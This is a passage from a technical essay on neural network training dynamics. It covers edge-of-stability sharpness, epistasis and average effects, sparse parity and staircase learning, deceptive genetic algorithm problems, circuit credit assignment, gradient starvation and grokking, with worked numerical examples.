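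Reducing the learning rate partway through a run raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped near the new limit, so the learning rate had been holding it down. The pattern held for eleven small image networks and a small language model.

Avoiding the edge would take far more training steps. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness along the gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps.

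The Hessian doesn't predict this behaviour any better than the slopes do. If the loss were exactly quadratic around the current weights, the oscillations would grow without limit. According to quadratic theory, the best learning rate at each step is 1 divided by the current sharpness, but when Cohen and colleagues tried that rule, it did worse than a learning rate fixed at 1 divided by the starting sharpness.

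In a simulation of the two-weight model, training converges even though it starts near a solution that is too sharp for the learning rate. The sharpness at any solution is x² + y². The weights start at (2, 0.55), and the learning rate is 0.5, which sets the limit on sharpness at 4. Gradient flow would stop at a nearby solution, (1.99, 0.50), where the sharpness is 4.2. Gradient descent can't settle there because it overshoots by more at each step, and over eleven steps the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.020. But each overshoot also reduces x² − y², by the rule given earlier, which moves the weights towards flatter solutions. Once the sharpness is low enough, the oscillations shrink, and training settles near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.8.

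Training this model ends with a sharpness further below the limit of 2/η than is usual for deep networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note the same difference for other simple models in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They constructed a function whose training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, as in deep networks, and proved why.

### Averaging out the oscillation

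Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explained the recovery by averaging over time. Suppose the weights oscillate around a central point w̄ in the sharpest direction u, and z is the current distance from the centre. With S standing for the sharpness, the gradient at the actual weights is approximately

∇L(w̄) + zSu + ½z²∇S

The middle term pushes the weights back and forth. As in the second section's average over a population, it cancels out and the third-order term remains. Here, following that term lowers the sharpness, and the average step over an oscillation is

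−η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of z². Larger oscillations therefore push harder towards flatter regions. The formula needs a value for σ², and Cohen and colleagues get one by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. The oscillations must be just large enough to cancel the rise that gradient flow would cause:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

The resulting smooth path, called the central flow, follows the gradient with any part removed that would push the sharpness past 2/η. The learning rate η therefore sets both the speed of training and the limit on sharpness, and that limit determines which solutions training can reach.

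One test of the central flow used a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and the curvature in a second direction reached it about 700 steps later. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow drifted steadily away. The formula also predicted the size of the oscillations. Barrett and Dherin's modified flow did only slightly better than plain gradient flow below the limit, and it failed once training reached the limit.

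At the edge of stability, a single run behaves somewhat like a population that varies in only a few directions. Its weights swing repeatedly across a range of values, which changes the average slope. The range widens on its own until the third-order interaction stops the sharpness from rising.

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally and justified it mainly by its accuracy. They found that it becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and that its errors accumulate on some problems, particularly with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since identified a limiting regime in which gradient descent formally approaches the central flow.

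Other recent work describes the oscillations in more detail. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real training the sharpness first overshoots this value and then swings back. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces this by giving the size of the oscillations its own equation, so that they take time to grow. In its test on an image network, the central flow and Edge Flow both matched gradient descent closely, but they were closer to each other than to the real run. *Rod Flow* (2026) tested another continuous model on the loss √(1 + (xy)²), which also depends only on the product of two weights. The model tracked gradient descent precisely as the weights bounced towards a solution flat enough for the learning rate.

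### Minibatches at the edge

These flows describe full-batch training, which engineers almost never use for large models. With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss generally stays below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle there. This quantity, which they call Batch Sharpness, is the curvature of each minibatch's loss in the direction of that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches.

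Suppose there are two training examples, with losses 2x² and 2y², where x and y are weights. Each loss has a curvature of 4 along its own gradient, so the Batch Sharpness is 4. The average of the two losses is x² + y², which has a curvature of only 2 in every direction. With a learning rate of 0.5, full-batch training reaches the minimum in one step. Training on one example at a time is exactly at the limit of stability, because each step flips the sign of one weight without making it smaller. Someone who examined only the full loss would conclude that training was far from that limit.

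Andreyev and Beneventano left open why minibatch training holds the full sharpness below 2/η, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) claims to have resolved this. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that an oscillating loss does not show that a minibatch run has reached the edge, since random batches make the loss oscillate anyway. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the sharpness limit depends on how an optimiser combines past gradients. For full-batch training with ordinary momentum, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the running average kept at each step. At the common setting of β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η, nearly twice the limit without momentum.

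## Targets that give single features no average signal

Interactions between inputs can make a gradient vanish within a single step, whereas interactions between weights change it from one step to the next. When an input has opposite effects in different contexts and they cancel, a learning method that uses only averages gets no information about that input, however much it matters.

### The product of two inputs

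Suppose a model receives two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is their product. Changing x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the target by 2 when x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1. The average target is zero for both values of x₁, so the regression slope on x₁ is zero, and the same holds for x₂. The two inputs together determine the target exactly, but the additive variance is zero and all the variance is epistatic.

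A linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can't learn the target x₁x₂. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is −2 times the average of x₁ × x₁x₂. Since x₁² is always 1, that is −2 times the average of x₂, which is zero.

If +1 is more common than −1, each input has a nonzero average effect. Let each input have mean m. The covariance of x₁ with the target is m − m³ and the variance of x₁ is 1 − m², so the regression slope on x₁ is m, the mean of the other input. The variance of the target is 1 − m⁴, of which 2m²(1 − m²) is additive.

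| Share of +1 in each input | Mean | Slope on each input | Additive share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

The target is the same product in every row. Someone who saw only the bottom row's data could reasonably conclude that the two inputs act almost independently.

### Additive variance from interacting genes

In the monkeyflowers from the first section, interactions between loci were common, but most of the genetic variance was probably additive. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes the same contrast between biological epistasis, in which variants interact at the molecular level, and statistical epistasis, in which a population's trait values depart from a linear model.

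Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, calculated the additive share of the variance for a diploid version of the product target, their simplest epistatic model. Two loci carry alleles B or b and C or c. The trait value is 2a for genotypes BBCC and bbcc, 0 for BBcc and bbCC, and a for any genotype with a heterozygous locus. If both loci have the same allele frequency, the additive share is 0% at a frequency of 50%, 14% at 40%, 43% at 30%, 69% at 20% and 88% at 10%.

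When C is rare, nearly everyone is either Cc or cc, and a straight line always fits the averages of two groups exactly. The slope depends on how common B is, but the difference between the two groups still counts as additive in the regression.

Most alleles are rare because every new mutation starts as a single copy and few spread far. Without selection, theory predicts that the frequency p of the allele that raises a trait follows a U-shaped distribution, proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. Averaging the model above over that distribution in a population of 1,000 gives an additive share of 92%, compared with 67% if all frequencies were equally likely.

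Hill and colleagues also compared twins. Identical twins share all their alleles and fraternal twins share half on average, so if genetic variance is additive and shared upbringing has no effect, identical twins should correlate twice as strongly. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlations were 0.58 and 0.29. Shared upbringing would lower the ratio and epistasis would raise it, so their effects could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues thought that unlikely. They also looked at maize. Crosses of inbred lines have allele frequencies of about one half, and so should show more non-additive variance than outbred populations. The additive share was 50% in the crosses and 57% in the outbred populations, a difference they called inconclusive.

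Some kinds of interaction produce little additive variance when many loci are involved. In one model, everyone has the same trait value except individuals that are homozygous for the recessive allele at every locus. If allele frequencies follow a U-shaped distribution, additive variance makes up 75% of the genetic variance with two loci but almost none of it with 100. Hill and colleagues argue that siblings would show almost no resemblance in such a trait, whereas they do resemble each other in real traits.

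Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) argue in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* that selection uses up most additive variance, so the variance that lasts is mainly non-additive, and that the additive variance geneticists estimate is probably an artefact of this non-additive variance. Recent work on yeast also shows that the additive share is not always large. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* found that, in a cross of several strains, genetic differences explained 95–99% of the variation in ten traits after 72 hours, while additive effects alone explained between 38% and 76%, depending on the trait.

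### Parity

Balanced inputs are the hardest case for a method that relies on average slopes, so they are a good test of gradient descent. The standard test is sparse parity, in which each of n inputs is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is the product of a hidden subset of k inputs.

A partly correct guess is no better than a wrong one. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂. The product of target and guess is x₃, which averages zero, so the guess is right exactly half the time. Only the full set of relevant inputs correlates with the target. With 50 inputs, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. The data identify the right one quickly, since the chance that any wrong set fits 25 random examples is below one in a thousand. Finding it is the hard part. An algorithm that learns only from imprecise averages over the data needs a number of queries that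 grows like nᵏ. (If the labels contain no errors, a method from linear algebra solves the problem quickly, but it fails once some labels are wrong.)

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary neural networks come close to this limit. The study covered 15 network designs on problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, using batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination of design, problem and batch size, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but faster on larger problems. In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

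### Where the signal comes from

Gradient descent can solve parity because a neuron does not respond equally to all inputs. For example, suppose a unit adds up five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The target is x₁x₂, and the loss is minus the target times the output, so training rewards agreement between them. Only the 16 of 32 possible inputs with a positive sum contribute to the average slope for each weight.

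Among those 16, x₂ is +1 more often than −1 and averages 0.375. The unit selects a group of examples with skewed frequencies, so x₁ has an average effect within that group, as it does in the lower rows of the first table. Over all 32 inputs, the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for w₁ and w₂ and +0.0625 for the other three weights. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the two relevant weights to about 1.19 and lowers the others to about 0.94.

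For a parity of k of the n inputs, the slope for a relevant weight measures how strongly the unit's on-off pattern correlates with the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. For an irrelevant weight, the product contains k + 1 inputs. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these correlations a Fourier gap. When all the weights start at 1, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so distinguishing relevant from irrelevant weights takes about n^(k−1) examples. With 51 inputs, that is about 50 examples for a parity of two inputs and about 130,000 for a parity of four, ignoring constants and logarithms.

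They turned this into a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that

- k is even, n is odd, and n is large compared with k⁴;
- the weights start at random values of +1 or −1, arranged in a particular symmetric way;
- the hidden layer has on the order of 2ᵏ units, with some further factors;
- each batch has at least on the order of nᵏ log n examples.

With suitable learning rates and weight decay, the expected loss then falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps that grows linearly with n and with 1/ε². But such a large batch reveals the relevant inputs in the first step, so the theorem doesn't explain why the experiments also worked with small batches, even of one example.

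### Progress that the loss does not register

To cover small batches, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network. It splits the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant input, then computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums together. They proved that, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, training with any batch size succeeds from about half of all random starting points. The number of steps grows roughly like (n/k)^(2k−1).

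This network also shows why accuracy can stay flat for so long. Suppose there are three blocks of 1,000 inputs, all weights start at 1, and training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps. The weights on irrelevant inputs have zero slope, so they never change. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other two, so all three stay equal and grow at a rate equal to their square. At time t, each equals 1/(1 − t).

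| Time | Relevant weights | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.99% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.2% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2% |

The 999 irrelevant inputs in a block add noise with a standard deviation of about 32, so the output is nearly useless until the relevant weight approaches that size. By time 0.9 the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the error rate is still close to 50%. Barak and colleagues proved that for any k of 3 or more, the share of training time that passes before the error rate falls to 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

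The long plateau could also have been a random search that eventually got lucky, so they ran several checks. A random search is most likely to succeed at the start, but none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. If each hidden unit were searching separately, a network with a million units would finish far sooner than one with a thousand, but the times levelled off as the networks widened.

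Parity is an extreme case, because a partial solution does no better than guessing. We don't know how many practical tasks contain a part like this, which Barak and colleagues list as an open question.

### Staircases

Many targets combine a product with simpler terms, and the simpler terms can make the product much easier to learn. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues named this the staircase property in 2021. The standard example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term after the first multiplies the previous term by a new input.

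For example, suppose we train one unit on the target x₁ + x₁x₂ with the same loss as before. The unit's output is s + ½s², where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Averaged over the four inputs, training increases w₁ at a rate of 1 + w₂ and w₂ at a rate of w₁. If both weights start at zero, x₂ has no average signal at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, three steps take w₁ to about 0.30 and w₂ to 0.03, and both keep growing.

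If the target is x₁x₂ alone, w₁ and w₂ change at rates w₂ and w₁, so both weights stay at zero. The simpler term lets them grow because, once w₁ is positive, the unit responds more strongly to changes in its input when x₁ is +1. Those examples then count for more in the average, which is again equivalent to making x₁ = +1 more frequent.

In 2022 Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed that a slightly looser version of this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning a target from a number of examples that grows only in proportion to d, the number of inputs. Their result is for very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in small steps on balanced binary inputs without repeating any example. The target must depend on a fixed number of the inputs. The looser version is not quite sufficient because some exceptional targets have coefficients that happen to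 cancel.

The three researchers extended the idea to harder targets in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). When a target is written as a sum of products of inputs, its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds, with the products ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has a leap of 4.

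They conjecture that training on one fresh example at a time takes about d steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and about d^(L−1) steps for a larger leap L. With 100 inputs, that means roughly 100 steps for a staircase of four terms and a million for the product of four inputs alone, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of this for normally distributed inputs, a limited class of targets and a modified form of training that adjusts the two layers in turn. In their analysis, the loss falls in a series of drops separated by plateaus, and the network picks up a new group of inputs at each drop.

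### Seeing the same examples twice

These limits assume that training uses each example only once. In 2024, Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that reusing examples can remove some of these limits. They studied normally distributed inputs and targets that depend on only a few directions, with batch size proportional to the number of input variables. Two large steps on the same batch were enough to find relevant directions for many targets that are not staircases.

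The first step moves a unit's weights along each example's input by an amount proportional to the example's label y. On the second pass, the unit's response to the same example has already shifted in proportion to y. The gradient multiplies this shift by y again, so it contains y² and higher powers. The first step would barely affect the response to a new example, because its input would be nearly at right angles to the earlier ones.

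Suppose the target is y = z³ − 3z, where z is one standard normal direction among many. The average of yz is zero, so a single pass over the data gives no signal about z at the start of training. But the average of y³z is 324, so a gradient that contains y³ points towards z.

This does not help with parity on balanced inputs, because the labels are always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1 and y³ is y. Repeating examples can still reduce the number of distinct examples needed to learn parity. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on fixed sets of examples, using batches of 32 and weight decay. With sets far smaller than nᵏ, the network first memorised the training examples and began to get new ones right only much later, a delay known as grokking. Too much weight decay stopped it from learning.

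### Averages that point the wrong way

A zero average isn't misleading, but in some problems every average favours the wrong answer. Researchers who study genetic algorithms call these problems deceptive. David Goldberg made them well known in the 1980s as a challenge to the usual explanation of why genetic algorithms work.

That explanation rested on schemas. A schema is a pattern with some positions left open. *Schemata and the Schema Theorem* gives the example (0,1,*), which matches both (0,1,0) and (0,1,1). John Holland's schema theorem says that if m strings in the population match a schema, the expected number in the next generation is at least

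m × (f/f̄) × (1 − d)

Here f is the average fitness of the matching strings, f̄ is the average fitness of the population, and d is an upper limit on the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the pattern. Short patterns with above-average fitness should therefore spread, and the algorithm was supposed to assemble them into good solutions.

The table shows a well-known deceptive problem with three bits.

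| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111. But if all eight strings are equally common, those starting with 0 average 19 and those starting with 1 average 11. A 0 is also better on average in the second position (17 against 13) and in the third (16 against 14). The averages for pairs also favor 0s, with 27 for 00* and 15 for 11*. Selection with complete reshuffling therefore starts by making 0 more common at every position.

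Gradient methods can fail in the same way. Let each bit be a weight between 0 and 1, and let performance be the average fitness of strings whose bits are 1 with those probabilities. At the centre, where every weight is ½, the slopes are −8, −4 and −2. A search that follows them reaches 000 and stays there. An asexual population that contained all eight strings would end up with 111. If 1 started with a frequency of 90% at every position, all three slopes would also point towards 111.

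The schema theorem also holds for deceptive problems, so it can't explain why a genetic algorithm does well. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, made this argument and traced the gap to an unstated assumption that fit parents tend to have fit offspring. If we apply the Price equation with a value of 1 for each string that matches a schema and 0 for each that doesn't, the selection term gives the part of the schema's growth due to fitness, and the transmission term covers what crossover and mutation break or create. Neither term measures how fit the new combinations are. To measure that, Altenberg applied Price's result to fitness itself, which brings in the covariance between parents' fitness and their offspring's.

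The theorem also gives only a lower bound, as Riddle (1999) points out in her lecture notes, because it leaves out the copies of a schema that crossover and mutation create. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, included those copies by defining an effective fitness for each schema. In their version, schemas with above-average effective fitness spread, and short schemas have no general advantage.

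### Recovering interactions from a trained network

Once a network has learned a target, its slopes can reveal interactions that averages hide. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) tested this on 10,000 simulated haploid individuals with 64 loci and five traits, for which the true effects were known. The alleles at each locus were equally common, there was no linkage disequilibrium, and the environment had no effect. Each locus interacted with at most one other, so at most 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs interacted for any trait. The additive share of variance ranged from 100% for the first trait to 12% for the fifth.

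A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to predict all five traits. On held-out individuals, it explained 99.7% of the variance in the most additive trait and 97% in the least additive one. The researchers then measured, for each individual, how the predicted trait would change if each input changed slightly. These measurements are slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs, so they describe what the trained network computes, whereas the gradients in earlier sections were slopes of the loss with respect to the weights.

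Suppose locus i has an additive effect βᵢ and an interaction βᵢⱼ with locus j, and each locus has a value of +1 or −1. An individual's slope for locus i is then βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ. Averaged over individuals, with p as the frequency of +1 at locus j, the slope is

βᵢ + βᵢⱼ(2p − 1)

This is Fisher's average effect. At p = 50% it equals βᵢ, and the network's average slopes closely matched the true additive effects. The variance of the slopes is βᵢⱼ² × 4p(1 − p), so a locus whose slope differs between individuals must interact with something. For the product target at the start of this section, βᵢ is 0 and βᵢⱼ is 1. With balanced inputs, the slopes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When each input has a mean of 0.5, the slopes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75.

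Comparing the slopes of individuals with different alleles also revealed which pairs of loci interacted. The estimated interactions were about 86% of their true size. Arcadia Science suspects that strong weight decay shrank them, though it did not test this.

The simulated conditions were much easier than real ones. When the researchers added enough random variation that genes explained only a quarter of each trait's variance, the network explained 5% to 21%, and the estimated additive effects fell to about 45% of their true size. For the second trait, the network's slopes still followed the true interactions, mixed with many false ones, even though it predicted less well than a perfect additive model would have. Averaging the estimates from 25 separately trained networks removed most of the false interactions, because only the true ones were consistent from one network to the next.

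## Whether training selects weights, circuits or whole networks

Slopes taken from a finished network can show which inputs interact, but not why training produced that network instead of another that fits the data equally well. That question is usually about something larger than a weight, such as an image classifier's habit of judging by colour instead of shape. Researchers call a group of weights that jointly compute something a circuit. Gradient descent assigns credit only to single weights, so we need a way to convert that credit into changes in circuits or habits like this one.

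### The credit a behaviour receives

Let U be a network's performance, and let x be any property that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the probability of a certain answer. Under gradient flow, each weight wᵢ changes at a rate of ∂U/∂wᵢ. By the chain rule, the property changes at a rate of

dx/dt = Σᵢ (∂x/∂wᵢ)(∂U/∂wᵢ) = ∇x·∇U

A writer on LessWrong proposed this rule in 2022 as a counterpart of the Price equation. It corresponds to genetic covariance, the part of the covariance between a trait and fitness that comes from genes. If α and β are the vectors of slopes of the trait and of fitness on the allele counts, and G is the covariance matrix of those counts, the genetic covariance is αᵀGβ. Under gradient flow, the identity matrix takes the place of G, as if all the weights varied equally and independently. Weights do vary this way in evolution strategies, where the covariance between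 x and U across the perturbed copies is about σ²∇x·∇U for small noise of variance σ².

In the two-weight model from the first section, with u = 0.5 and v = 1, performance and the output uv both have slopes of 1 in u and 0.5 in v, so the output rises at a rate of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The quantity u² − v² has slopes of 1 and −2, so its rate of change is 1 − 1 = 0, which agrees with the earlier result that gradient flow keeps it constant.

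The rule also shows why training can neglect a useful behaviour. Suppose an agent sees juice in a fraction f of its trials, approaches it with probability a, and earns a reward of 1 whenever it does. The average reward is fa, so a increases at a rate of f|∇a|². If a single weight w controls the behaviour through the logistic function a = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the slope of a is a(1 − a), and

da/dt = f a²(1 − a)²

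The table compares this rate at f = 1 with p(1 − p), the rate at which selection would spread an allele at the same frequency if its advantage were also 1.

| Probability or frequency | Behaviour under gradient flow | Allele under selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

When the agent approaches the juice only 1% of the time, it rarely earns the reward that would reinforce the behaviour. The logistic curve is also nearly flat there, so a change in the weight barely changes the probability. Only the first effect slows the allele, because it spreads by being copied. The behaviour takes about 108 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 95 of them pass before it reaches 10%. In a larger network, the factor a²(1 − a)² still applies, multiplied by the sum of the squared slopes of w with respect to the weights that determine it.

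The problem comes partly from how this agent learns. If the training data showed it the right action directly and the loss were −ln a, the rate would be a(1 − a)², which is 100 times as fast when a is 1%.

### Weights that several circuits share

Suppose two circuits share the weight s, with strengths C₁ = sp and C₂ = sq, and all three weights equal 1. Each extra unit of C₁ raises performance by 5, and each extra unit of C₂ lowers it by 2. The slope of performance is then 5 − 2 = 3 with respect to s, 5 with respect to p and −2 with respect to q.

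The slope for s is the sum of the credit it receives in both circuits, and we can't tell from the total of 3 that one of them does harm. The harmful circuit, C₂, even grows at first, at a rate of 1, because it gains 3 from the increase in s and loses 2 from the decrease in q. If each circuit had its own copy of s, C₂ would fall at a rate of 4. The increase is brief, since q continues to fall.

We can write the same result for whole circuits:

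dC₁/dt = K₁₁U₁ + K₁₂U₂

Here U₁ = 5 and U₂ = −2 are the circuits' effects on performance, and Kᵢⱼ = ∇Cᵢ·∇Cⱼ. In the example, K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 2 and K₁₂ = 1. The equation has the same form as Lande's, with K in place of the genetic covariance matrix. A harmful circuit can grow because it shares a weight with a useful one, just as a harmful trait can spread because it shares genes with a useful one.

When the properties are the network's outputs on different examples, researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. It changes as the weights change during training, but only slightly in very wide networks with suitable starting weights. Researchers often study that case because the mathematics is much easier.

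### Gradient starvation

Circuits can affect each other's credit without sharing weights, because they contribute to the same loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is large when the network is confident and right. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 but only 0.007 when m is 5. So an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently provides almost no gradient for learning anything else.

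Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly, but the first is twice as large, so that m = 2w₁ + w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₂ reaches 1.24 after 100 units of gradient flow. Without the first feature, w₂ would reach 4.57, even though the second feature is equally informative in both cases.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they described frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength in a network with a fixed kernel, provided that the features overlap in the training examples. Features that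 never appear in the same example would not affect each other. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the proof concerns the response after training and does not show that gradients shrink during training.

The 2020 paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from ever becoming very confident, so every example continues to provide some gradient. In one test, the network had to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. In another, a network had to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark after training on photographs in which only 0.85% of the people were blond men.

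| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, all faces | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, blond men | 40.4% | 83.2% |

A quarter of the digit labels were deliberately wrong, so perfect digit reading would have scored 75%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73%, which shows that shape was learnable, but ordinary training relied on colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. When the images contained colour and no digit, it and the ordinary network were both right only 9.4% of the time. But the decoupled network was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it when both were present. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose the settings for the digit experiment and tuned four separate settings for the hair experiment.

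In a simpler test, slightly shifting a set of points let a straight line just separate the two classes. A network with 500 hidden units then ignored one of the two coordinates, although it had used both before the shift. Dropout did not help. It changes which units are present, but learning a second feature still stops reducing the loss once the first is sufficient.

Starvation is probably not the only reason networks learn shortcuts, features that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found, mainly by analysing linear networks, that shortcuts tend to be the features the kernel learns fastest. They could still dominate when the researchers controlled the margin, which is how far examples lie from the boundary between classes. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of image models with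 and without the misleading feature in the data, and found that no single layer was responsible. Early layers mostly helped to encode the shortcut, while later ones mostly lost the feature the task required.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treated the training examples as the competitors instead. In their model, each example pushes the weights towards either a shortcut subnetwork or a core subnetwork, and its payoff depends on how well its push agrees with the average update. They predicted that full-batch training would end up favouring the shortcut and that minibatch training would end up favouring the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. However, they assumed that the two subnetworks already exist and don't affect each other, so the model can't explain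 how either one forms.

### Competition between memorising and generalising

In grokking, the delay that Barak and colleagues saw with parity, one circuit seems to replace another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a memorising circuit forms quickly, while a generalising circuit forms slowly but can produce the same output with smaller weights. Weight decay then shifts the network towards the generalising circuit.

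Suppose each unit of weight g in the generalising circuit adds 3 to the correct output, and each unit of weight m in the memorising circuit adds 1. Let F be the benefit of one more unit of output, and let λ be the strength of weight decay. The weights stop changing when 3F = λg and F = λm, so g is three times m and the generalising circuit contributes nine times as much output. Early in training, g is small and F is large, so m grows. As g grows, F falls and m shrinks, although the memorising circuit computes the same thing throughout.

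Varma and colleagues simulated two such circuits as fixed lookup tables, each scaled by a product of two trainable weights. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other, so the researchers could slow down a circuit's learning by giving it a small starting weight. Grokking appeared when the generalising circuit learned more slowly than the other circuit and was more efficient. When both learned at the same speed, the loss on new examples fell with the training loss. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never grew.

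A memorising circuit must store each additional example, so unlike a generalising circuit, it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. This implies that the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Once the networks had learned this perfectly, they continued training them on only some of the examples. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on new examples collapsed to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As their account predicted, the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

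The collapse is hard to explain from the weights of the generalising circuit alone. The network already got every remaining example right, and the researchers added no new ones. Removing examples meant that the network could memorise the rest with smaller weights.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that training might end with a mixture of circuits if they were similarly efficient. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes near the threshold. Most did not end with partial accuracy on new examples, but at least six did, including one that stopped at 83%. They suspect that many of these partial cases would have generalised fully with more training.

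The main weakness of this account is its reliance on weight decay, since grokking also occurs without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour the same circuits. Results since then have been mixed:

- *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained without weight decay for a very long time and saw networks lose their ability on new examples, though the dataset had not shrunk. The efficiency account does not predict this.
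- *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay after a network had grokked. The network continued to generalise, so weight decay was not necessary to maintain the circuit. It mainly compressed the weights.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to predict the model size at which grokking begins from the speeds of memorising and generalising. When weight decay varied, the measured speeds did not improve on a prediction from the task and the weight decay alone, but only 19 of 42 cases provided usable data.

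*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites recent surveys concluding that several mechanisms can coexist, depending on the loss, network and training method.

### Strategies that share a layer

Circuits can also help each other form. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines in-context learning, a model's ability to perform a new task from examples in its input. This ability sometimes appears during training and later disappears.

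They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. A model could find the matching character and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Because each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training, a model could also remember the character's label and choose it if it appeared in the sequence. Swapping the two labels in a test sequence makes the strategies give opposite answers.

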